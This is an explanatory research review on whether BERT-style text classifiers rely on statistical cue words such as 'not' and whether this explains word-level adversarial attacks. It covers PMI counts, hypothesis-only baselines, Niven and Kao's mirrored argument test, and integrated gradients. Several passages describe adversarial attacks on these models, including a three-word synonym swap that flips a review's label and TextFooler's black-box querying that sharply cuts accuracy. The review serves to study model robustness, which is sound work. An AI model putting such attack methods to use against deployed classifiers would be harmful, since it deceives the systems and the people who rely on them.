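# Do neural language models rely on statistical cue words, and does this explain word-level adversarial attacks?

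## What are cue words and word-level attacks?

A cue word is a word whose presence in a text predicts the text's label in a given dataset. In a collection of film reviews, "Spielberg" is a cue word if most of the reviews that contain it are favourable. In a reasoning test, "not" is a cue word if it appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. A word-level attack is a search for word changes that flip a text classifier's answer but would not change a human reader's. Since 2019, researchers have used cue words to explain these attacks. They propose that the classifier depends on a few cue words, so an attacker who replaces those words changes its answer.

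### Classifiers and their tasks

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. Many of the classifiers in this debate are versions of BERT, a neural network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). They trained it in two steps. In pre-training, which needs no human labels, the network learned to fill in hidden pieces of words from the text on both sides, using about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, researchers fit the network to one task by adding a single output layer and adjusting all the parameters (110 million in the smaller version) so that the outputs better match the labels on a set of examples. BERT is small and old compared with the systems of 2026, but researchers still use it for experiments on cue words.

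Two tasks recur in this research. Sentiment classification means determining whether a text is favourable or not; "the acting is awful and the plot drags" is negative. Natural language inference (NLI) means determining whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs built on image captions. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails that there are at least three people on the dock, is neutral on whether the woman sells the sticks to support her family, and contradicts the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

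### Finding cue words by counting

Take an invented set of 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and count the reviews that contain each of five words.

| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | PMI with the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 40 | 10 | 0.68 (positive) |
| Spielberg | 40 | 10 | 0.68 (positive) |
| awful | 5 | 45 | 0.85 (negative) |
| film | 200 | 200 | 0 (neither) |
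| luminous | 1 | 0 | 1.00 (positive) |

The last column is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

For "wonderful" and the positive label, p(word, label) is 40/1,000, or 0.04. The word occurs in 50 reviews, so p(word) is 0.05, and p(label) is 0.5. If the word and label were independent, p(word, label) would be 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The actual value is 1.6 times as large, so the PMI is log₂ 1.6, or 0.68. "Film" occurs equally often under both labels, so its PMI is zero and it is not a cue word here.

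"Luminous" has the highest PMI in the table even though it appears in only one review, which is a known weakness of the measure. Gururangan and colleagues addressed this by adding 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI. Doing the same to every count in the table lowers the PMI of "luminous" to about 0.01 and that of "wonderful" to 0.16. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a significance test, z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label, p₀ is the share expected by chance, and n is the number of occurrences. "Wonderful" gets a z of 4.2 and "luminous" a z of 1.0, so only "wonderful" differs significantly from chance.

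### Same counts, different reasons

"Wonderful" and "Spielberg" have identical rows in the table, but most people would say that only "wonderful" should influence a classifier. "Wonderful" is a task-relevant word, which means it predicts the label because its meaning bears on the task. "Spielberg" is a spurious cue, which predicts the label only because of how people made or sampled the data. The sample here happens to contain more praise than criticism of Spielberg's films.

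In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) looked for pairs of sentences that differed in one word but had nearly the same context, and checked whether their human labels differed too. A positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one with "rare" in place of "refreshing", which suggests that "refreshing" affects the label. A sentence about the direction of Spielberg matched one about the direction of Kevin, and both were positive, which suggests that the name doesn't affect the label. This test requires a close match in the data, and often there isn't one.

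A well-documented source of spurious cues in NLI is the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, and Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no" and "never" were strong signs of contradiction. Jaimes (2025) found in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled a contradiction.

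A training algorithm that only minimises error has no means of separating the two sorts of word. Standard training, fine-tuning included, lowers a single number, the average loss over the n training texts:

(1/n) × Σ loss( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output for text i, yᵢ is the correct label, and the loss grows as the two diverge. The formula includes nothing about why a word goes with a label. In the invented reviews, four out of five texts containing "wonderful" are positive, and so are four out of five containing "Spielberg". Taken alone, each word lowers the loss by the same amount. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) write in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". Pre-training probably favours "wonderful" slightly, since BERT starts fine-tuning with some information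 about how people use the word, but the loss itself does not favour it.

Classifiers trained on film reviews can learn to treat actors' names as cues for sentiment. A simple word-count classifier trained by Wang and Culotta gave the name of the action star Steven Seagal more weight than the word "failure". *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers inserted actors' names into the training reviews at a rate of 5%, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The classifier was right on 75.9% of unmodified test reviews. Accuracy rose to 87.0% when reviews contained the name associated with their sentiment, and fell to 57.4% when they contained the name associated with the opposite sentiment. The researchers kept the pre-trained network (a compact version of BERT)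 fixed and trained only the final layer, so a fully fine-tuned model might show a larger or smaller effect.

Ordinary testing tends to miss this reliance on spurious cues, because test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same cues. Errors appear when the data change, for instance when a model that treats "Spielberg" as a sign of a positive review is given a negative review of one of his films.

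### Where the distinction gets difficult

Gardner and colleagues reject the distinction between "wonderful" and "Spielberg". They argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. A competent reader works out the sentiment from how the words combine, so in a fair test, each label would be equally likely given any one word.

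Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. But reviewers could easily have disliked pizza, whereas it is hard to imagine them using "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein also used a toy grammar to show that words are uncorrelated with the label only if several probabilities, including how often writers use negation, balance exactly. Some correlation is therefore nearly unavoidable, and identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task as well as word counts. This position seems better for explaining attacks, because if every cue word is spurious by definition, we can't ask whether an attacker exploits spurious cue words or legitimate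 ones.

"Not" is harder to classify, because its link with contradiction might count as genuine, as Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) observe in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain this with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the word were replaced with something else. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" is often necessary, since one can't tell whether "the differential will not grow" contradicts a premise without seeing the "not", but it is rarely sufficient. In NLI, "not" is therefore partly relevant to the task and partly a spurious cue left by crowd workers' habits. A good model has to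 respond to "not", but it shouldn't answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears, whatever the rest of the text means.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example for text is an altered input that changes the classifier's answer even though the meaning, and therefore the correct label, should be the same. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write this as two conditions on an original text X and its altered version X′:

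F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

F is the classifier, Sim is an automatic score of how similar two texts are, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. Sim is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. Some altered texts score at least ε even though their meaning has changed, and in those cases a different answer from F is not a mistake.

One published example starts with a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack replaced three words to produce "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." A human reader would still see a complaint, but the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. The classifier was a WordLSTM, an older kind of network than BERT that processes text word by word.

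Jin and colleagues worked in the black-box setting, where the attacker does not know the classifier's design, parameters or training data. The attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs, which here included the confidence score as well as the label. A black-box attacker therefore can't find the cue words by counting words in the training set, and has to find influential words by submitting trial texts.

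Researchers usually measure an attack's success by after-attack accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has altered them. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack, provided that the original labels still fit the altered texts. Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%.

### The claim and its three parts

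In July 2019, Niven and Kao reported in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* that BERT's score on a test of argument comprehension came from exploiting cue words, especially "not". The same month, Jin and colleagues cited that finding to support aiming their attack, TextFooler, at the few words that most influence a prediction.

Explaining word-level attacks by cue words involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a word correlates with a label in the data, which anyone can check by counting. The second is that a trained model uses the word, meaning that its output depends on the word and would change if only that word were removed. The third is that an attack succeeds because the model uses the word in this way.

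A word can correlate with a label without a model relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that in the NLI dataset MNLI the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present as when it is absent, but that this alone doesn't show whether a BERT model trained on the data relies on the word. To find out whether models use such patterns, they had a language model rewrite texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and measured how much the classifier's probability changed. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label in MNLI, BERT used nine and the closely related RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio was 10.01. A rewrite can't hold every other property of a text fixed, so these results are only estimates, but they are much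 better evidence of use than a word count.

A model's use of cue words does not establish that they cause attacks to succeed, either. In the film-review pair above, the attack changed "contrived", "situations" and "totally". "Contrived" is a criticism and so relevant to the task, while "situations" has no obvious connection with sentiment. The change in the prediction doesn't by itself show whether any of the three was a cue word in the training data. The classifier may have been bad at handling "engineered circumstances", in which case the words the attack inserted explain the change, rather than the ones it removed. A word can also influence a particular prediction without being a cue word. "Film" has a PMI of zero in the invented reviews, yet deleting it from a single sentence could still change a classifier's output.

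Reviewers have sometimes treated evidence that models use cue words as evidence that this use makes them vulnerable to attack. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write that reliance on superficial patterns "inevitably leads" to adversarial vulnerability. Their example is a multiple-choice reading test on which attackers fooled BERT by adding distracting information to the text. Adding text differs from replacing a word with its synonym, and a model that is weak against one may not be weak against the other for the same reason.

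## What did the argument-comprehension study show about BERT?

The finding that Jin and colleagues cited comes from one small dataset. Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which a model reads a short argument and chooses which of two unstated assumptions makes it work. Guessing gets 50%, BERT's best run got 77%, and untrained people get about 80%. Niven and Kao thought BERT's score was suspiciously high because the questions require knowledge of the world that it had not been given, so they looked for another explanation.

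### The task

Every question has a claim, a reason for the claim and two candidate warrants. A warrant is an assumption that links the reason to the claim. If someone tells you to take an umbrella because it is raining, the warrant is that getting wet is bad, which people usually leave unsaid.

In Niven and Kao's main example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason offered for it is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google". The wrong option, or alternative, is "All other search engines redirect to Google". If the alternative were true, people would end up on Google whatever they chose, and the reason would support the opposite claim. (Benjamin Heinzerling, in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, complains that this is a strange use of "redirect", but the logic is clear enough.) All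 the questions have the same structure:

reason + warrant → claim

reason + alternative → not claim

Ivan Habernal and colleagues built the dataset from reader comments on *New York Times* debates. In *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020) trace its cue words to how annotators wrote the warrants. The annotators wrote the wrong warrant first, then changed it as little as possible to produce the correct one. The smallest change that reverses a sentence is often to insert "not", so "not" appeared more often in correct warrants than in wrong ones.

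The dataset has 1,970 questions: 1,210 for training, 316 for development (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 444 for testing. The human figure comes from 173 crowd workers, who answered ten questions each and averaged 79.8%. People who knew the task well averaged 90.9%. When 21 systems competed on the test questions in 2018, the winner got 71.2% and the runner-up 60.6%.

BERT scored each warrant separately, taking the claim, the reason and that warrant as input. The warrant with the higher score was its answer. A word that tends to raise a warrant's score can therefore determine the answer, whatever the argument is about.

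Niven and Kao trained the larger version of BERT 20 times with different random seeds. Five of the runs failed to learn even the training questions properly, which can happen when BERT has so few examples. Over all 20 runs, the mean test accuracy was 67.1%, the median 71.2% and the maximum 77.0%. Without the five failed runs, the mean was 71.6%. Niven and Kao's explanation concerns the run that reached 77.0%.

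### How much is "not" worth?

To find cue words, Niven and Kao counted the words in the warrants and calculated three quantities for each word k, over n questions:

applicability: αₖ = number of questions in which k appears in exactly one of the two warrants

productivity: πₖ = (number of those questions in which the warrant containing k is correct) / αₖ

coverage: ξₖ = αₖ / n

A cue word's productivity is how often you would be right if you always chose the warrant containing it. With two options, a productivity of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Coverage is the share of questions on which you could apply the rule. The strongest single cue was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64 over the whole dataset.

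These two numbers give the accuracy of a very simple strategy, which is to choose the warrant with "not" when only one has it and to guess otherwise:

accuracy = π × ξ + 0.5 × (1 − ξ)

For the whole dataset this is 0.61 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36, or about 57%. The last column of the table shows the result of the same formula for each part of the data.

| Questions | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy of the strategy |
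|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 59.9% |
| Development | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55.3% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57.0% |

On the test questions, where BERT scored 77%, using "not" alone would beat guessing by about one and a half percentage points, so it can't come close to explaining BERT's score. If cue words explain the score, many of them must work together. Niven and Kao found other weak cues, mostly common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and some productive pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". They counted only single words and pairs, so there could also be longer or more complicated patterns.

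BERT seems to have been good at combining cues. Niven and Kao compared it with a bag-of-vectors model, which represents a text by its words and ignores their order. Given only the warrants, BERT scored 71.2% in its best run, while the bag-of-vectors model scored 60.6% in its best run. On the questions that were easy for each model, BERT relied less on "not" than the two simpler models Niven and Kao had trained. They concluded that BERT had learned when to ignore "not" and use other cues. This makes BERT a poor example of a model that depends on one or two giveaway words.

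### Removing parts of the argument

A partial-input test gives the model only part of each question, so any score above chance must come from cues in that part. Researchers had already used this test for NLI by hiding the premise. Niven and Kao retrained BERT without the claim, without the reason, and without either.

| What BERT received | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
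| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

BERT reached 71% without seeing the claim or the reason, though without them there is no argument to understand. Giving it the reason raises its maximum score by four points, and giving it the claim raises it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to get BERT's full score of 77%, and conclude that spurious cues account for all of it.

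The warrants-only result is striking, but adding the gains from the reason and the claim to it is a weak argument. The sum uses the best of 20 runs in each row, which depends partly on luck. With 444 test questions, the standard error of a score near 77% is about two points, as large as the whole gain from the claim. The medians show no such gains. Including the reason lowers the median from 67.5% to 57.4%, and including the claim instead lowers it to 50.3%, probably because many of those runs failed to train. The sum also assumes that cues in the reason and cues in the claim help on different questions, which nobody checked. It is safer to compare the medians for the warrants alone and the full input, which were 67.5% and 71.2%, and conclude that the warrants were enough for most of BERT's gain over chance.

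A partial-input test shows only that a model could score 71% from the warrants alone. It doesn't show whether the model with the full question got its answers that way, because two models can have the same accuracy while being right about different questions for different reasons.

A model could also pick the correct warrant by its plausibility instead of by cue words. Other search engines really don't redirect to Google, so a model with some knowledge of the world might prefer that warrant because it is true. If annotators tended to make the correct warrants more believable, part of the 71% would come from plausibility. Relying on plausibility still isn't understanding an argument, but it differs from counting "not", and an attacker couldn't remove that signal by swapping one word.

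### The mirrored test set

Niven and Kao's second experiment is much better evidence about what the full model was doing. Because the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim, they could make a second version of each question by negating the claim and switching the correct answer. In the second version of the Google question, the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly". The reason and the two warrants stay the same, but the correct warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. The new test set contains both versions of each question, for a total of 888 questions.

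A model that ignores the claim must score 50% on this set. It receives identical input for each original question and its copy, so it gives both the same answer, which is correct for only one of them. The same reasoning applies to any cue word in the warrants. If "not" is in the correct warrant in 61 of 100 applicable questions, it is in the correct warrant in 39 of the 100 copies, so its productivity over all 200 is 0.5. In Niven and Kao's runs without the claim, accuracy was at most 50.2%, two questions above half, presumably because a few pairs don't match perfectly.

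BERT with the full question did hardly any better, with a mean accuracy of 50.4%, a median of 50.5% and a maximum of 53.3%. If a run understood a share p of the arguments and answered the rest from the warrants alone, its expected accuracy would be p + (1 − p)/2. The maximum therefore corresponds to understanding about 7% of the arguments, and the mean to less than 1%.

Half of the mirrored set is the original test set, so BERT's result is worse than "random" suggests. If these runs kept their usual accuracy of about 71% on the originals, they must have scored about 30% on the copies to average 50.5%. A score of 30%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, means that BERT mostly chose the same warrant even though the claim had been negated. Unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain this, since most of the negated claims already appeared elsewhere in the dataset.

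The paper gives conflicting descriptions of BERT's training data, which matters for interpreting the results. According to the updated text, Niven and Kao trained on the original data and used mirrored data only for development and testing. The caption of the results table still says that they used "adversarial training" data, meaning mirrored data. An erratum on their code page, *Probing Neural Network Understanding of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), confirms the text's version. The training file contains the original claims, plus copies with the two warrants swapped, and no negated claims. The same page reports a bug in how the first experiments set their random seeds. After fixing it, Niven and Kao got a maximum of 77.5% on the original test set and 53.9% on the mirrored one, so the bug did not materially change the results.

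BERT was therefore trained on questions that could often be answered from the warrants alone, and tested on questions that could not. Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension" is close to right about those 20 runs, but it would be wrong as a claim about what BERT can learn. Niven and Kao report in a footnote that training on mirrored data leads to scores above chance, which they attribute to patterns that link words in the claim to words in the warrant.

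The study supports the first two of the three claims about cue words. The word counts show that words in the warrants correlate with the label, and the mirrored test shows that BERT's answers depended on the warrants and hardly at all on the claim. But the study doesn't show which words produced any particular answer. Niven and Kao deleted whole claims and reasons, never single words. They also didn't measure attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much the network draws on each word when it processes another, so the study doesn't show that BERT "attends" to cue words in that technical sense.

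The study contains no word-level attack, although Niven and Kao call the mirrored questions an "adversarial dataset". Heinzerling objects to the name because the questions don't mislead a model in the way adversarial examples do. More importantly for TextFooler's use of the study, the mirrored test is the reverse of an attack, because the correct label changes and the model wrongly keeps its answer. BERT responded too little to a change in the claim, whereas an attack needs a model that responds too much to a change of wording. A model could have both faults, perhaps even from the same cause, but evidence of one doesn't establish the other.

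### Later results on the mirrored questions

The 2018 competition systems had the same problem as BERT. Rodrigues and colleagues got six of them working again and ran them on the revised data, where they scored between 46.6% and 55.5%. The winner fell from 71.4% in their rerun on the original questions to 50.0%. The competition's organisers had noticed the negation cues and described a way to remove them, but had not applied it to the competition data.

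Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested nine models without fine-tuning. They joined the reason, a warrant and the claim into one sentence, and took the model's choice to be the version with the higher average probability per word. Without fine-tuning, the models had seen no labelled questions from which to learn that "not" marks the correct warrant. All nine did slightly better on the mirrored questions than on the originals. BERT's larger version went from 47.7% to 51.7%, and the best model, RoBERTa-Large, from 54.3% to 59.9%. This fits the view that BERT learned to rely on cues such as "not" during fine-tuning, from the 1,210 training questions.

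Two years after Niven and Kao's study, *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) reported that a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large averaged 81.5% over five runs on the mirrored questions, higher than the score that had made Niven and Kao suspicious. T5-Large averaged 74.3%, and GPT-2 Medium only 54.0%. These models were trained as well as tested on mirrored questions, so their training data differed from Niven and Kao's. The jump from 50% to 81.5% reflects both a better model and training data that made the claim useful for choosing an answer.

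Branco and colleagues doubted that RoBERTa understood the arguments. In their partial-input tests, it scored 83.1% on the full question and 50.0% without the claim, the only score possible in that case. Without the reason, it still scored 78.5%, which they take as a strong sign of a shortcut.

Mirroring makes every cue in the warrants alone useless, but cues that combine a claim word with a warrant word still work. Suppose exactly one warrant in each question contains "not", and in 60% of the original questions the claim and the correct warrant match, meaning that both contain "not" or neither does. The mirrored copy reverses the claim and switches which warrant is correct, so the two still match in 60% of the copies. A model that only matched negations would therefore score 60% on the mirrored set without understanding the arguments.

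But a more innocent explanation is that the reason is nearly redundant in some questions, so a good reader would do well without it. For example, a person who never saw the reason in the Google question could still work out that "All other search engines redirect to Google" goes with the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly. Knowing how people score when the reason is missing would help us choose between the explanations.

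Another experiment by Branco and colleagues suggests that at least some of the ability is real. They trained RoBERTa on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and then tested it on the mirrored arguments without further training. It scored 62.7%, which is 12.7 points above chance. Cues peculiar to the argument dataset can't explain that margin, since the model had never trained on that dataset. The model is also unlikely to have memorized the test questions, because a search of the pre-training texts found no 13-word overlaps.

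Researchers still use the task in 2026, though no longer mainly to test BERT-like models. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes choosing the warrant among 46 argumentation tasks for large language models such as GPT-4.1. It uses the original dataset rather than the mirrored one. When a model is prompted with instructions alone, this is less worrying than it would have been in 2019, because the model is given no labelled questions from which to learn the cues. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, have a language model write the missing assumptions instead of choosing them, and use a logic program to check whether the claim then follows.

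Branco and colleagues also ran TextFooler against RoBERTa on the mirrored questions, with stricter similarity limits than usual. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.6%. They also recomputed productivity for the most widespread words and word pairs in the warrants, including "not", and got 0.5 for every one. An attack can evidently reduce accuracy sharply even on a dataset where the most obvious single-word cues carry no information about the label.

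Branco and colleagues interpret the fall as a symptom of subtler shortcuts because they assume that attacks exploit whatever shortcuts a model has learned. That assumption is what is in dispute, so the fall can't also be evidence for it. Their CommonsenseQA results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this assumption. RoBERTa scored close to chance when given only the questions or only the answers, so the dataset showed little sign of shortcuts, yet TextFooler still cut its accuracy from 73.8% to 53.6%. The loss was smaller than on the other three datasets they attacked, which fits their interpretation, but four datasets that differ in subject, length and number of options are weak evidence.

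## Do classifiers in other tasks depend on cue words, and how can one tell?

Niven and Kao's dataset has fewer than 2,000 questions, so BERT may have relied on cue words because it had little else to learn from. NLI is a fairer test because SNLI and MNLI (a similar dataset whose premises also come from fiction, letters and phone calls) each have hundreds of thousands of examples. Researchers have looked for cue words in them by counting words, by scoring each word's contribution to a prediction, and by rewriting texts to see whether the prediction changes. Counting shows only what a model could have learned. Rewriting comes closest to proving that a model uses a cue, though it also has problems.

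### Cue words in the data

A hypothesis-only test is a partial-input test for NLI in which the model gets the hypothesis but not the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the single words and word pairs in the hypotheses. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

Their PMI lists suggest how crowd workers produced the cues. Entailed hypotheses often contain "animal", "instrument" or "outdoors", because replacing "dog" or "guitar" with a more general word is an easy way to write something true. Neutral hypotheses contain added details such as "tall", "sad" and "popular". "Sleeping" marks contradiction because it rules out almost any other activity, and "cat" probably does so because many of the photos show dogs. The instructions may have contributed, since the example shown to SNLI's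 workers described two dogs running through a field and its entailed hypothesis mentioned animals outdoors. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the 67% must come from many cues together.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The table shows six of the ten datasets, including two where the network did no better than this baseline.

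| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Commonest label | Hypothesis only | Best full model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowd workers | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MNLI | Written by crowd workers | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| FN+ | Automatic paraphrases of the premise | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.5% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
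| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |

On SPR, the model did better without the premise than any published system had done with it. SPR asks questions you can answer from general knowledge, such as whether the experts or the campaign in a sentence were sentient, so cue words in the usual sense don't explain this result. In FN+, each hypothesis is the premise with one word replaced by a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences. Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that the model had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 it had correctly labelled as not entailed. Of the entailed ones, 88% were grammatical, against 20% of the others. A hypothesis-only score can therefore reflect world knowledge or bad grammar as well as cue words.

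To find out how much full models gain from these patterns, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. I think the hard score is at least as strong evidence against that conclusion. A model that only repeated the hypothesis-only classifier's answers would score zero on the hard examples, so a model scoring 72.7% must get a lot from the premise. The gap between the two scores is compatible with some reliance on cues, but the hard examples could also be harder for other reasons.

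### The argument that every cue word is an artifact

Gardner and colleagues, who count every significant correlation between a single word and a label as an artifact, explain how these correlations arise with a simple model of how people write data. Suppose a writer starts from a fair source with two labels, but whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative text, the writer throws that text away with probability r and draws another. Among the remaining texts that contain "amazing", the share of positive ones is

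p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0, the share is one half. With r = 0.2, a mild bias, it is 0.556. Collecting more data the same way leaves the share at 0.556 but makes the bias easier to detect. In their significance test, the z-score for the imaginary "amazing" would be about 1.1 after 100 occurrences and 11 after 10,000. For SNLI, they corrected for testing 28,000 words at once, which requires a z-score of roughly 5. "Amazing" would reach that threshold after about 2,000 occurrences.

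Applied to SNLI, the test flags many more words than a PMI list would, including common ones. "For" and "to" have the highest z-scores for neutral, probably because workers added purposes to their sentences, and "there" has the highest for entailment. Gardner and colleagues then checked whether models had learned to associate such words with labels. They gave a fine-tuned model one word alone, first as the premise and then as the hypothesis, and averaged the probabilities. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the label's probability was higher for the high-scoring words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

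So a model trained on SNLI has learned which label goes with which word. But as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, a one-word input is nothing like a real NLI example. With no other evidence, even a good model might rely on such associations, so the test doesn't show how much the word affects the prediction in a full sentence.

Replies to Gardner and colleagues have mostly been about what "spurious" should mean. Eisenstein also points out that a word can affect the label without correlating with it, which matters for detecting cues. Imagine a dataset in which these four sentences are equally common.

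| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The pizza was great | Positive |
| The pizza wasn't great | Negative |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive |

Each word appears equally often under both labels, so every PMI is zero and no word is a cue word. Yet changing "was" to "wasn't", or "great" to "disappointing", reverses the label every time. A model that has learned this dataset properly will depend strongly on these words, even though word counts don't identify them as cues. Word counts can also mislead in the other direction, by flagging words that a model doesn't use.

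The example also shows a limit of cleaning up data. Word pairs such as "wasn't great" still predict the label perfectly, and if you balanced the pairs as well, nothing would be left to learn from. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* argues more generally that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place, while too much removes meaningful signal. I think the test by Gardner and colleagues is a good way to find correlations, but deciding which ones are harmful requires other evidence.

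### Scoring the words behind a prediction

Attribution means scoring how much each input word contributed to one prediction. An obvious score is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when you slightly change the numbers that represent a word. It fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either one is enough to make a classifier certain that the review is positive. Let a and b be the strength of the two words, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let the output be

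f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

With both words present, slightly weakening either one leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Deleting either word also leaves the output at 1. The gradient and deletion methods therefore both wrongly indicate that neither word matters.

Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the gradient all the way from a blank input to the real one:

1. Choose a baseline input that carries no information, here a = b = 0.
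2. Move from the baseline to the real input in m small, equal steps, strengthening all the words together.
3. At each step, calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each word.
4. Average each word's gradients and multiply by the distance the word has moved from its baseline.

As a formula, with x for the word's value and x₀ for its baseline:

score = (x − x₀) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂x, measured at step k of m

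In the example, both gradients are 1 over the first half of the path, until a + b reaches 1, and 0 over the second half. Each gradient averages 0.5, so each word scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output with both words and the output with neither. The method's main attraction is that the scores always add up in this way, given enough steps.

The method also has weaknesses. A real model represents each word as a list of hundreds of numbers, and a text made of half-strength words is unlike anything in its training data. The scores depend partly on how the model responds to these unfamiliar inputs, and on the choice of baseline.

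Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, used integrated gradients to compare what BERT relied on with the cue words in its training data. They ranked words by local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies the PMI of a word and a label by how often the two occur together:

LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

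LMI favours common words. In the invented film reviews, "luminous" has the highest PMI, but its LMI is only 0.001, compared with 0.027 for "wonderful". Du and colleagues describe the ranking as a long-tailed distribution, with a few high-scoring words in the head and many low-scoring ones in the tail. The head, which they define as the top 5% of words, contains mostly function words such as "the" and "is", punctuation, numbers, and negations such as "not", "no" and "never".

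They then checked how often BERT's highest-scored words came from the head, on MNLI and on FEVER, a dataset in which models decide whether evidence supports a claim.

| Dataset | Top word is in the head | One of the top two is | One of the top three is |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| FEVER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

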